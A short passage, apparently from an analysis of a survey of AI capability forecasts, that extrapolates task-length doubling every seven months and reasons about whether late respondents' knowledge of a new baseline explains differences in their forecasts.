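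Doubling this new value every seven months gives 6.7 hours for the end of 2026, almost twice what the same method gives from the old baseline. Respondents who answered in the last three days of the survey could have known about the result. If they forecast much higher values for December than everyone else but gave equally late dates for eight-hour tasks, the old baseline would explain the other respondents' lower December forecasts but not their late dates.
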